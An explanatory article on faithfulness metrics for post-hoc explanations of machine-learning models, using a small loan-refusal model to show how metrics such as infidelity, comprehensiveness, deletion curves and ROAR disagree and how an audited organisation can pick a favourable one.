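# Faithfulness metrics for AI explanations in audits: how they work, how they are gamed and what tamper resistance requires

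## What does an auditor learn from an explanation?

A faithfulness metric scores how accurately an explanation of an AI model's output represents what the model does. Banks, employers and courts use machine-learning models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or bail, and many of these models are too complicated for anyone to read. When an outsider asks for the reasons behind a decision, the organisation can use a separate program to produce an explanation and attach a score as evidence that the explanation is accurate. An auditor then has to work out how much the explanation and score reveal about the model.

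A model is a function that turns an input into an output, such as a photograph into a label, a film review into "positive" or "negative", or a loan application into a risk score. Training sets the function's internal numbers from examples, and nobody writes its rules down. A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output that a separate procedure, or the model itself, produces afterwards. Separate procedures don't change the model (Seth and Sankarapu, 2025, *Bridging the Gap in XAI*), so they suit systems already in use. Most post-hoc explanations are local, which means each one covers a single decision about a single input.

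The most common form of explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its influence on one output. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) uses rationales, which select part of the input as the basis for the output, such as one damning sentence in a film review, but don't assign numbers. A counterfactual explanation names a change that would have altered the result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of an applicant who is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 and learns that £45,000 would have been enough.

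### Where the numbers come from

LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), is one of three attribution methods that come up constantly in this field. It needs no access to the model's internals. It makes many altered copies of the input, each with a random selection of words deleted or image patches greyed out, and records the model's output for every copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to those results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original and limiting how many features the formula may use. The formula's coefficients are the attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful unless it is a full description of the model, so LIME is designed only to be accurate near one input. They also suggested measuring how well the formula fits the altered copies and showing users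 the result, which is a kind of faithfulness score.

Gradient saliency is older and needs access to the network. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computes the derivative of a class score with respect to every pixel, which is the rate at which the score changes when the pixel changes slightly. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole map. But a derivative only describes how the score behaves near the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the function 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by about 0.99, but the slope at x = 1 is only about 0.03, so saliency would rate x as nearly irrelevant even though it accounts for the entire increase.

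*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. SHAP treats the features as the players. The calculation starts with every feature removed, restores them one at a time, and records the change in output after each. That change usually depends on the order, so a feature's Shapley value is its average over all possible orders. The values always add up to the difference between the output for the real input and the output with every feature removed.

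Most models need a value for every feature, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with a reference value. SHAP, as Lundberg and Lee define it, averages the model's output over the values the missing features might have had. The simplest alternative is to use one fixed reference value per feature. The number of calculations grows quickly with the number of features. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact Shapley values at around twenty features, beyond which software estimates them from a sample.

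### A loan model small enough to check by hand

Suppose a bank's model calculates a refusal score from three yes-or-no facts about an applicant: missed payments, high debt and a short job history. Every applicant starts at 0.1. The model adds 0.5 for missed payments, high debt or both. A short job history adds another 0.3, but only if the applicant also has at least one of the other two problems. An applicant with all three scores 0.9.

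Removing a feature here means giving it the value of an approved applicant, who has no missed payments, low debt and a long job history, and who scores 0.1. That leaves 0.8 to divide among three features. There are six orders in which to restore them:

| Order of restoring | Missed payments | High debt | Short job history |
|---|---|---|---|
| payments, debt, job | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
| payments, job, debt | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 |
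| debt, payments, job | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| debt, job, payments | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| job, payments, debt | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| job, debt, payments | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **0.30** | **0.30** | **0.20** |

Whichever of missed payments and high debt is added first is credited with the full 0.5, and also with the 0.3 if job history has already been added. Averaging over all possible orders gives 0.30 each for missed payments and high debt and 0.20 for job history, which sum to the required 0.80.

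These numbers are correct, but they leave out the most important fact about the model, which is the "or". A second bank could simply start from the same 0.1 and add 0.3 for missed payments, 0.3 for high debt and 0.2 for a short job history. Its model would also give this applicant 0.9, with the same Shapley values. But someone whose only problem is missed payments would score 0.6 at the first bank and 0.4 at the second. An auditor who has only one applicant's attribution cannot tell which bank's model produced it.

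### Why there is usually no correct explanation to compare with

The loan model has no hidden parts, but it still has no single right attribution. Occlusion, for example, removes one feature at a time from the full application and measures how much the score drops. Removing the missed payments leaves the score at 0.9, because high debt is enough on its own. Removing the high debt also leaves it at 0.9, while removing the job history lowers it to 0.6. Occlusion therefore assigns 0 to missed payments, 0 to high debt and 0.30 to job history, the feature that Shapley values rank last.

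A linear fit like LIME's, but with equal weight on all eight combinations of features, gives coefficients of 0.325, 0.325 and 0.225, and predicts 1.025 for an applicant who actually scores 0.9. If the bank refuses everyone above 0.5, the smallest change that gets the applicant approved is to clear both the missed payments and the debt, without changing the job history. The arithmetic is correct in each case, and the results differ because each procedure measures something different about the same function.

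Explanations of a real model's prediction can differ widely. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) applied four attribution methods to one model's prediction about one person, using an income dataset with twelve features. SHAP gave a large share to the first feature, while DiCE ranked the ninth highest. On a standard German credit dataset, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each individual. They argue that a complicated function generally has no "true internal reason" for its output, and that asking which of two reasonable explanations is more correct is like asking which of two ways of clustering the same data is more correct. Researchers can rule out absurd explanations, such as those that ignore the model altogether, but many others remain.

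Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that work by adding up feature effects, only Shapley values meet three requirements together: the attributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets nothing, and a feature whose contribution grows never loses credit. This theorem narrows the choice of formula, but it applies only once somebody has decided what removing a feature means, and it leaves open which reference value should replace a removed feature. Sarpong and Commey use the product of two features, both equal to 1, as an example. With both reference values at 0, each feature receives half the credit. If one feature's reference value is 1 instead, the other feature receives all the credit.

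A metric therefore has no known correct explanation to compare against. Most metrics instead test for something that should happen if the explanation is good, typically that the output changes when someone removes the features with the highest attributions.

### Faithful, plausible, stable

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a given input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, whether or not it is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers kept confusing the two. They argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check would not have needed the explanation. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge reads a prediction that a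 defendant will reoffend, along with convincing reasons that had nothing to do with the prediction.

Explanations can improve people's decisions without being faithful, so better decisions do not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, although the highlighting has no connection with how the model works.

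An explanation that is faithful but implausible can be the most useful thing an auditor sees. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The explanation made no sense as a way to tell the two groups apart, but it was excellent evidence about the classifier, because "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A reviewer who scored explanations by how sensible they looked would have given this one a low score.

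The same caution applies to comparisons with human judgement. DeYoung and colleagues assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer. They treat overlap between a model's rationale and the human one as a measure of plausibility only, because the overlap does not show that the model relied on those words.

Stability is how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. Seth and Sankarapu put stability metrics in a different family from faithfulness metrics. This separation makes sense, because a procedure that attributed every refusal to missed payments would be perfectly stable but often wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some researchers use stability to test faithfulness, on the assumption that a model's reasoning is similar for similar inputs. But where a model's behaviour changes abruptly, such as at a debt threshold, a faithful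 explanation should change abruptly too.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be judged by degree, so that users can say when an explanation is good enough for a given purpose. An explanation is simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and they expect that a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

### Three parties who want different things

An audit involves the auditee, the organisation whose model is examined; the auditor, who examines it; and the affected person, about whom the model helped to make a decision. According to Wachter and colleagues, the affected person may want to understand the decision, contest it, and find out what to change to get a better result next time. For the applicant at the first bank, the counterfactual is probably the most practical of the explanations above.

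The auditor wants to know how the model treats applicants in general and whether it breaks the law, often with very limited access. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) describes a setting in which she can send inputs to the model and see its final decisions, but not its probabilities or what type of model it is. She must also find out whether the auditee is disguising what the model does.

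Auditees have reasons to disclose little, some of them legitimate. Wachter and colleagues mention trade secrets, other people's privacy, and the risk that applicants will game the system. Bordt and colleagues add that a bank that expects its explanation to be used in a complaint has an incentive to choose one that nobody can contest. They call such situations adversarial, in contrast to cooperative ones, such as engineers debugging their own model, where everyone wants the most informative explanation available. Having many reasonable explanations to choose from is convenient in a cooperative setting, but it lets an auditee in an adversarial setting pick the one that suits its interests.

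Bordt and colleagues also argue that an auditor who can query the model should ignore the auditee's explanations and test the decisions directly. That is hard to dispute when the audit concerns something like unequal treatment of two groups. But someone still has to check whether the explanations are accurate, because an affected person may receive one and act on it.

### The model, the explanation and the score

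Suppose the bank sends the auditor the attribution 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20, with a note that it scored 0.95 out of 1 on a faithfulness metric. The auditor cares about the model, but the bank has kept the model and sent only a claim about it (the explanation) and a claim about that explanation (the score).

The auditor can learn about the model from the score only if two conditions hold. First, the score must be higher for more faithful explanations and for no other reason. Second, the explanation must concern the model that decides on real applicants, not a harmless substitute that the bank connected for the audit. If the bank tried twenty versions of the metric and reported the best result, the 0.95 may reflect the repeated attempts more than the quality of the explanation. If the bank connected a substitute, the 0.95 may be accurate but apply to a model that has never refused a real applicant.

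A bad score is also hard to interpret. Missed payments have a Shapley value of 0.30, yet removing them from the full application leaves the refusal score at 0.9. A metric that removes one feature at a time would count this as an error in the explanation, even though the explanation's arithmetic is correct and the mismatch comes from the "or" in the model.

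## How is faithfulness measured?

Almost every faithfulness metric involves changing the input, running the model again and checking whether the output changes as the explanation implies it should. The metrics differ in what they change and how they turn the result into a score. For four of the eight common metrics, a lower score indicates a more faithful explanation.

f(x) is the model's score for the output being explained, such as an applicant's refusal score or the probability of "goldfish" for a photograph. A metric tracks this same score throughout, even if the model would label the altered input differently. φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, and "x without S" is the input with the features in the set S deleted or replaced by reference values.

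### Predicting the size of the change

Infidelity treats an attribution as a forecast. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, draw a random perturbation I, which is a list of amounts to subtract from the features. Multiplying each amount by that feature's attribution and adding up gives the predicted fall in the output. The score is the average squared error of the prediction:

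infidelity = average over I of ( Σ Iᵢφᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)) )²

Lower is better. Zero means that the forecast was right for every perturbation, and there is no upper limit.

In the loan model, each fact is 1 or 0 and the approved applicant has three zeros, so removing a fact means subtracting 1. The Shapley values for missed payments, high debt and a short job history were 0.30, 0.30 and 0.20. Removing the missed payments should therefore lower the refusal score by 0.30, but the score doesn't change, so the squared error is 0.09. High debt gives the same error. Job history gives an error of 0.01, because the score falls by 0.30 instead of 0.20. If the perturbations are these three removals, each equally likely, infidelity is 0.19 ÷ 3, or about 0.063. The occlusion attribution (0, 0 and 0.30) has an infidelity of 0 because it consists of exactly those three measurements.

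Yeh and colleagues prove that the choice of perturbation determines which attribution has the lowest possible infidelity. Occlusion has the lowest when the perturbation removes one feature at a time, once each attribution is multiplied by the feature's value. Shapley values have the lowest when the perturbation removes groups of features with a particular weighting, and the gradient has the lowest when one feature changes by a vanishingly small amount. A low infidelity therefore means little unless the report states the perturbation. For images, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing square patches, because deleting scattered pixels loses very little information if their neighbours remain.

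Faithfulness correlation uses similar ingredients and drops the requirement that the amounts match. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, fix a subset size, draw random subsets of that size, and set the features in each subset to their reference values. For every subset they record the sum of its attributions and the fall in the output. The score is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two:

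faithfulness correlation = correlation over S of ( Σ φᵢ for i in S , f(x) − f(x without S) )

The correlation ranges from −1 to 1, and higher is better. Multiplying every attribution by 100 leaves it unchanged but would make the infidelity score much worse. Bhatt and colleagues also warn that their estimate may be off because they sample only some of the feature subsets. For an applicant with twelve features, there are already 924 subsets of size six.

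The same correctly computed attribution can get the worst possible score or the best, depending on the subset size. With subsets of one, the loan applicant's two largest Shapley values belong to the facts whose removal changes nothing, and the correlation is −1. With subsets of two, the attribution sums are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, the falls are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.3, and the correlation is +1. Extreme correlations are easy to get with only three data points, and a real model would probably give less extreme ones.

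In its catalogue of explanation metrics, the German research centre DFKI groups infidelity and faithfulness correlation with completeness checks, which compare the sum of the attributions with the total change in output. Shapley values pass a completeness check by construction, so the check is useless for them.

### Taking the evidence away, or keeping nothing else

Rationales have no numbers to add up, so they need a different kind of test. DeYoung and colleagues use two. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the model's confidence when somebody deletes the rationale R from the input. Sufficiency is the fall when somebody deletes everything else:

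comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without R)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(R alone)

Higher comprehensiveness is better because it means the prediction depended on the words in the rationale, while lower sufficiency is better because it means those words nearly support the prediction by themselves. The name "sufficiency" is easy to misread, and "sufficiency loss" would be clearer.

Some papers reverse the scale so that higher sufficiency is better. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024) gives a score of 1 if the model keeps its prediction on the rationale alone and 0 if it doesn't. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, keep the original definition but reverse its sign when they rewrite eight metrics in a common form. An auditor who receives only a sufficiency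 score of 0.8 therefore can't tell whether the explanation is good or bad.

One explanation of the loan refusal names only the missed payments. Removing them leaves the score at 0.9, so comprehensiveness is 0. Keeping only the missed payments lowers the score to 0.6, so the sufficiency loss is 0.3. A second explanation names only the short job history. Removing it lowers the score to 0.6, so comprehensiveness is 0.3. Keeping only the job history lowers the score to 0.1, so the sufficiency loss is 0.8.

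| Explanation | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency loss (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0 | 0.3 |
| Short job history | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Missed payments and high debt | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Missed payments and short job history | 0.3 | 0 |

The two metrics rank different explanations highest, although all eight scores are correct. When an explanation can name only one fact, comprehensiveness ranks job history highest because it is the only fact whose removal changes anything. Sufficiency ranks missed payments highest because a short job history has no effect unless the applicant has another problem as well. The metrics still disagree when an explanation can name two facts. Comprehensiveness then ranks missed payments and debt highest, while sufficiency ranks missed payments and job history highest.

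The same tests can be used on attributions once they are converted into rationales. DeYoung and colleagues do this by keeping the k words with the highest attributions, where k is the average length of the human rationales in the dataset. To avoid depending on a single k, they also average the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, and call this average the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC).

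Neither score has a natural scale. A score of 0.1 could be high for one model and low for another, so it is useful to compare scores with those of a random ranking. On film reviews, removing the words that LIME ranked highest gave an average comprehensiveness of 0.187, against 0.058 for randomly ranked words. Keeping only LIME's words lowered the model's confidence by 0.093, against 0.330 for random ones. But on a dataset of medical trial reports, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.006 and the random ranking's was −0.001. The model performed poorly on that dataset, so there may not have been much for any ranking to find.

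Scores can also be negative. On a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, LIME had a sufficiency of −0.154, which means the model was more confident with a fraction of the passage than with all of it. Negative comprehensiveness is a bigger problem for an explanation, because it means the model became more confident in its answer when the supposed reason for it was removed.

### Deletion and insertion curves

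For images, the usual approach is to remove pixels gradually and track how the model's score falls throughout. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) wanted a test that didn't depend on where people think the evidence should be.

Their deletion test ranks the pixels by attribution, sets the top batch to zero, records the model's probability for the original class, and repeats until the image is blank. Plotting the probability against the fraction of pixels removed gives the deletion curve. Insertion runs the other way, starting from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restoring the top-ranked pixels first. The score in each case is the area under the curve. Since the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, that is the same as the curve's average height:

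deletion area = average over k of f(x without the top k pixels)

insertion area = average over k of f(blurred x with the top k pixels restored)

The probability should collapse early during deletion and recover early during insertion, so a low deletion area and a high insertion area are good. Petsiuk and colleagues tested their own attribution method, also called RISE, on the ImageNet photo collection with a standard network called ResNet-50. It had a deletion area of 0.108 and an insertion area of 0.727, compared with 0.122 and 0.694 for LIME.

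The deletion test replaces pixels with blank ones, while the insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores them. Petsiuk and colleagues found that restoring pixels onto a plain background can create evidence that was never in the photograph. If the restored patch is oval, for example, the model may classify it as a balloon. Starting from a blur reduces this problem because it leaves fewer sharp edges. Blurring works badly for deletion, though, because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred region from its surroundings. These choices are sensible in practice, but they give the two tests different reference values.

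Deletion and insertion also suit different kinds of attribution map. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real photograph, while insertion starts from an artificial image (black in the paper's experiments). Sharp maps tend to do better on deletion, while spread-out maps tend to do better on insertion because they restore more of the secondary information early on. The paper favours deletion because its altered images stay closer to the original. That is true for the first few steps, but the image is blank by the end of the test.

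The definition of "deletion" needs checking because it varies between papers. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) defines a deletion curve that removes the top-ranked features last and records how far the output has moved. A low area under the curve is still good. But if the deletion and insertion tests use the same reference values, this deletion area is always one minus the insertion area, so reporting both adds no information. The two areas do not have this relationship in Petsiuk and colleagues' version.

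Møller and colleagues then train a network to produce attributions that directly maximise the insertion area. This is reasonable if the area measures what the user cares about, but it also means that a high area may come from an explanation optimised for that test.

### Adding noise

The last two metrics leave the features in place and disturb them. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for explanation methods, calls them the prediction gap on important features (PGI) and the prediction gap on unimportant features (PGU). The usual disturbance for numerical features is Gaussian noise, meaning random amounts from a bell curve centred on zero:

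PGI = average of | f(x) − f(x with noise on the top k features) |

PGU = average of | f(x) − f(x with noise on all the other features) |

An explanation scores well if its PGI is high and its PGU is low. The vertical bars denote absolute value, so a rise in the output counts as much as a fall. In comprehensiveness, a rise counts against the explanation. *Accurate estimation of feature importance faithfulness for tree models* (2024) notes that some papers calculate PGI for one fixed set of important features and others average it over many sets, so two PGI values may not be comparable even for the same model and noise.

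The amount of noise can determine whether PGI distinguishes a right explanation from a wrong one. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (2025) uses a model with two features that outputs 1 if the first is above zero and ignores the second. For an input where both features equal 2, the right explanation ranks the first feature highest. An explanation that ranks the second feature highest has a PGI of 0, because noise on that feature never changes the output. Noise on the first feature changes the output only if it pushes the value below zero. That happens about 16% of the time with a standard deviation of 2, but only about three times in 100,000 with a standard deviation of 0.5, where the right explanation scores practically the same as the wrong one. The paper argues that nobody can choose the right amount of noise without already knowing what the explanation should look like.

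Adding noise to yes-or-no facts makes no sense, so the noise-based metric can't be used on the loan model, but the other six can. The table compares the Shapley values with the occlusion attribution. Removing a fact means replacing it with the approved applicant's value, and ties are broken in favour of missed payments.

| Metric | Better | Shapley (0.30, 0.30, 0.20) | Occlusion (0, 0, 0.30) |
|---|---|---|---|
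| Infidelity, removing one fact | low | 0.063 | **0** |
| Infidelity, removing two facts | low | **0.040** | 0.213 |
| Faithfulness correlation, subsets of one | high | −1 | **1** |
| Faithfulness correlation, subsets of two | high | **1** | −1 |
| Comprehensiveness of the top fact | high | 0 | **0.3** |
| Sufficiency loss of the top fact | low | **0.3** | 0.8 |
| Deletion area | low | **0.50** | 0.57 |
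| Insertion area | high | **0.57** | 0.50 |

Shapley values do better in five rows and occlusion in three, so a bank could send an auditor either attribution and cite a standard metric on which it does better.

### When the altered input is too strange

All of these calculations assume that the model's output on an altered input is evidence of how it handled the original. This assumption is safe for the loan model, because all eight combinations of facts describe ordinary applicants. But a photograph with half its pixels blacked out is out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data), so training gives no assurance about what the model will do with it.

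Text has the same problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) notes that evaluations typically delete words or replace them with fixed values, and argues that altered inputs should resemble the training data. Sufficiency seems especially vulnerable, since testing it may require a model trained on whole film reviews to classify four disconnected words. Altering applicant data can also produce unrealistic inputs. For example, if a test gives a 22-year-old the fifteen-year job history of a typical approved applicant, the model has to score someone who started work at seven.

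The score may then fall because the removed feature was important or because the model can't handle the altered input. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large the second effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with a constant value, and a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered photographs therefore still contained most of what a network needed to classify them, and the original network failed largely because they were unlike the photographs it was trained on.

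This can make a bad explanation look good. Hooker and colleagues built an artificial dataset with sixteen features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. The existing model's accuracy still fell quickly, which would have counted as support for the ranking in a deletion test.

One remedy is to replace the missing features with realistic values from a generative model, which learns to produce plausible data. Sarpong and Commey describe this as the principled solution, but note that someone then has to check the generative model as well.

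### Retraining the model

Hooker and colleagues' remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), lets the model adapt to the altered images. The procedure computes an attribution for every training and test image and replaces the top-ranked pixels with the average colour. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. They did this with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels replaced, averaging five training runs each time. A sharper fall in accuracy indicates a better attribution method, because it means the method found pixels whose information was hard to recover from the rest.

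On the artificial dataset, ROAR exposed the bad ranking. Accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed, because the ranking placed the four informative features last.

On real photographs, gradient saliency did no better than a random ranking of pixels. Neither did guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals on the way back through the network, or Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat the random ranking. Both compute attributions for fifteen noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of those attributions and VarGrad takes their variance. Plain SmoothGrad, which takes the ordinary average, was worse than a single estimate and took fifteen times as much computation.

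One objection is that the retrained network is a different model from the one under examination. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this, but argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original model too. If accuracy doesn't fall, either the original model didn't use those pixels or the same information was available elsewhere in the image. They argued that testing at several levels of removal should reveal such redundancy, because accuracy will drop suddenly when the last copy of the information is removed.

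That defence is reasonable for comparing attribution methods in general, but much weaker for an audit. Suppose a bank's model relies on applicants' postcodes, and income and occupation together reveal nearly the same information. A model retrained without postcodes will learn to use income and occupation instead, with hardly any loss of accuracy. ROAR would then give a poor score to an attribution that correctly ranked postcode first. The auditor wants to know how the bank's original model treated real applicants, but ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained model that was never used to decide their applications.

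ROAR also needs the training data and a large computing budget, and an outside auditor may have neither. It gives one result for an attribution method across a whole dataset, so it can't show whether a particular applicant's explanation is faithful. Sarpong and Commey still consider it one of the more defensible criteria, because it deals with the out-of-distribution problem explicitly. Shanklin and colleagues leave it out of their common scheme, which covers only tests of a fixed model.

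### Filling in the gaps instead

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found a further flaw in ROAR. Suppose a model has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good attribution highlights the object, so ROAR blanks it out. But the retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the blank patch, so accuracy doesn't fall and the good attribution gets a bad score.

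They show that this follows from how the test works. Its result depends on how much information about the class is left in the altered image, and that quantity splits into three parts:

information left in the image = information in the remaining pixels + information in the shape of the mask − a correction for overlap

Only the first part gives information about the attribution. The correction can cancel the second part, but it is zero whenever someone could tell from the altered image exactly which pixels are missing. A patch of a single reserved colour identifies those pixels, so the shape of the mask then counts in full.

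Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the outline of the removed region hard to see. Rong and colleagues report that with this method, skipping the retraining made no significant difference to the results and reduced computation by up to 99%. ROAD's rankings of attribution methods also agreed much better whether the most or least important pixels were removed first. In earlier tests, changing that order often produced quite different rankings.

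In an audit, ROAD's main advantage over ROAR is that it tests the audited model itself. But the filled-in images are still artificial, and the method relies on neighbouring pixels being similar. A missing word can't be filled in as simply from the words around it, nor an applicant's debt from adjacent spreadsheet columns. Even for images, *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found a persistent bias towards blurry attribution maps in both ROAR and ROAD, so smoothing a map may improve its score without adding any information about the model.

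## Why do faithfulness metrics disagree?

Researchers have proposed far more metrics than the eight described above. In *Unifying VXAI*, the source of the DFKI catalogue mentioned earlier, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) tried to collect every automatic test of explanation quality in the literature. They found original proposals in 362 publications.

Keyword searches work badly in this field because new metrics usually first appear in papers about new explanation methods, and researchers have no common vocabulary for metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues therefore used database searches mainly to find surveys, then followed the surveys' references. They went through 1,459 papers, screened 866 of them in full, and kept the 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. Of these, 317 came from the references, 39 from a manual search, and 6 from the database searches.

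Those papers contained more than 400 metrics. Dembinsky and colleagues combined metrics that measure the same property in similar ways, many of which differed only in a setting or a dataset, and ended up with 41 groups. Some groups concern brevity, computing time or agreement with human expectations. Eighteen aim directly at fidelity, the review's word for faithfulness, and three more do so partly, which is more than for any other property. Eight of the 41 groups are based on a single publication each.

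Few of these metrics come with a threshold for a good score. The review also didn't run any of them, so it can't show how often they agree. Other researchers have compared metrics on a smaller scale and mostly found that they disagree.

### Running the metrics against each other

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tested whether metrics were reliable, meaning consistent, with statistics that psychologists use on exams and questionnaires. They couldn't test whether the metrics were valid because they had no correct attribution maps to compare with. A reliable metric can still be consistently wrong, but they argue that a valid one has to be reliable.

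They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and produced attribution maps for all 10,000 test images with gradient saliency, gradient times input, SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer. For comparison, they made a fifth map with an ordinary edge detector, which outlines objects and doesn't use the network. They scored the maps with three tests. The first was the usual deletion test, which removes the most relevant pixels first. The second removes the least relevant pixels first, which should hardly change the class score. The third was a version of faithfulness correlation that changes one pixel at a time.

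The two deletion tests ranked the methods in roughly opposite orders. Gradient times input and SHAP did best when the most relevant pixels were deleted first. When the least relevant pixels were deleted first, gradient times input came last, and the best methods were deep Taylor decomposition and the edge detector, whose map contains no information about the network.

Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether each metric ranked the methods in the same order from image to image, using Krippendorff's alpha:

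α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means that the rankings are the same on every image, and 0 means that they are random. Researchers often treat anything below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value in the experiment was 0.48, and it dropped to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose position was the easiest to predict. Without the edge detector, alpha for the single-pixel test was below 0.1.

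A low alpha doesn't necessarily mean a metric is bad. If SHAP explains frogs better and gradients explain trucks better, even a perfect metric would rank them differently on different images. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) nevertheless reuses this test on the premise that a metric should ideally rank methods identically on every image. The low correlations between metrics are harder to explain this way. Across images, the single-pixel test and the most-relevant-first test had a correlation of 0.34 for gradient saliency and 0.00 for SHAP. Tomsett and colleagues studied only one network and one dataset, and they present their result as proof only that such metrics can be unreliable.

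Faithfulness metrics also disagree on spreadsheet-type data. *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023), from researchers at the US bank Capital One, compared PGI with two other metrics. One was an ablation test, which disturbs features in order of attribution and tracks how fast the model's performance falls. The other was bottleneck distance, which measures how closely a set of explanations resembles the sets that other methods produce. The three metrics showed little consensus across four public datasets and one artificial one.

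In one experiment with a known answer, they used a logistic regression, which is simple enough to have exact attributions. They shuffled the explanations among a growing share of the data points, so that more and more were matched to the wrong one. A working metric's score should get steadily worse, but only the ablation test's did. PGI went up and down, and bottleneck distance hardly changed until half of the explanations were misplaced.

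*Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* (Azzolin, Longa and colleagues, 2025) studies graph neural networks, which take networks of nodes and links, such as molecules, as input. An explanation is a part of the graph. It is strictly sufficient if no change to the rest of the graph affects the output, and strictly necessary if every change to the explanation affects the output. Nobody can try every change, so each metric is based on a particular kind of change and a particular way of measuring its effect. The paper proves that, for some models and graphs, using a different kind of change can move the score from one end of its scale to the other.

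That is a worst case, and their experiment shows a milder effect. One version of the sufficiency test gave the models LECI, GSAT and CIGA scores of 81, 78 and 65. Another version gave them 82, 84 and 73, so the top two changed places. The gaps between those two are about as large as the variation between training runs, so the swap alone is weak evidence.

In *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*, Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) applied some of the same reliability checks to attributions that explain a model's uncertainty instead of its prediction. Two of their metrics were meant to measure the same property, whether added uncertainty shows up in the attribution, but the correlation between them was close to zero.

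### Three choices inside every metric

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega offer an account of how metrics can conflict even when nobody has made a mistake. They rewrite each of eight common metrics as a combination of three choices: which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to judge the model's response to each, and how to combine the judgements into a score.

Comprehensiveness makes a single comparison and judges it by the fall in the model's score, so it has no results to combine. Faithfulness correlation makes one comparison for each random subset, judges each by a pair of numbers, and combines the pairs into a correlation. A rewritten metric must rank every pair of explanations as the original does. Its judging rule may use no information about the model except the model's scores for the original and altered inputs.

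The eight metrics then fall into three families:

| Family | What a faithful explanation should do | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Its numbers predict or track changes in the output | Infidelity, faithfulness correlation |
| Dependence | Disturbing the features it picks out moves the output | Comprehensiveness, area over the perturbation curve, PGI |
| Retained support | The features it picks out keep the output high, or disturbing the others leaves the output alone | Sufficiency, insertion area, PGU |

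Metrics within a family can be very similar. Comprehensiveness and the area over the perturbation curve use the same judging rule and differ only in that the first removes a single set of features and the second removes a series of increasingly large sets.

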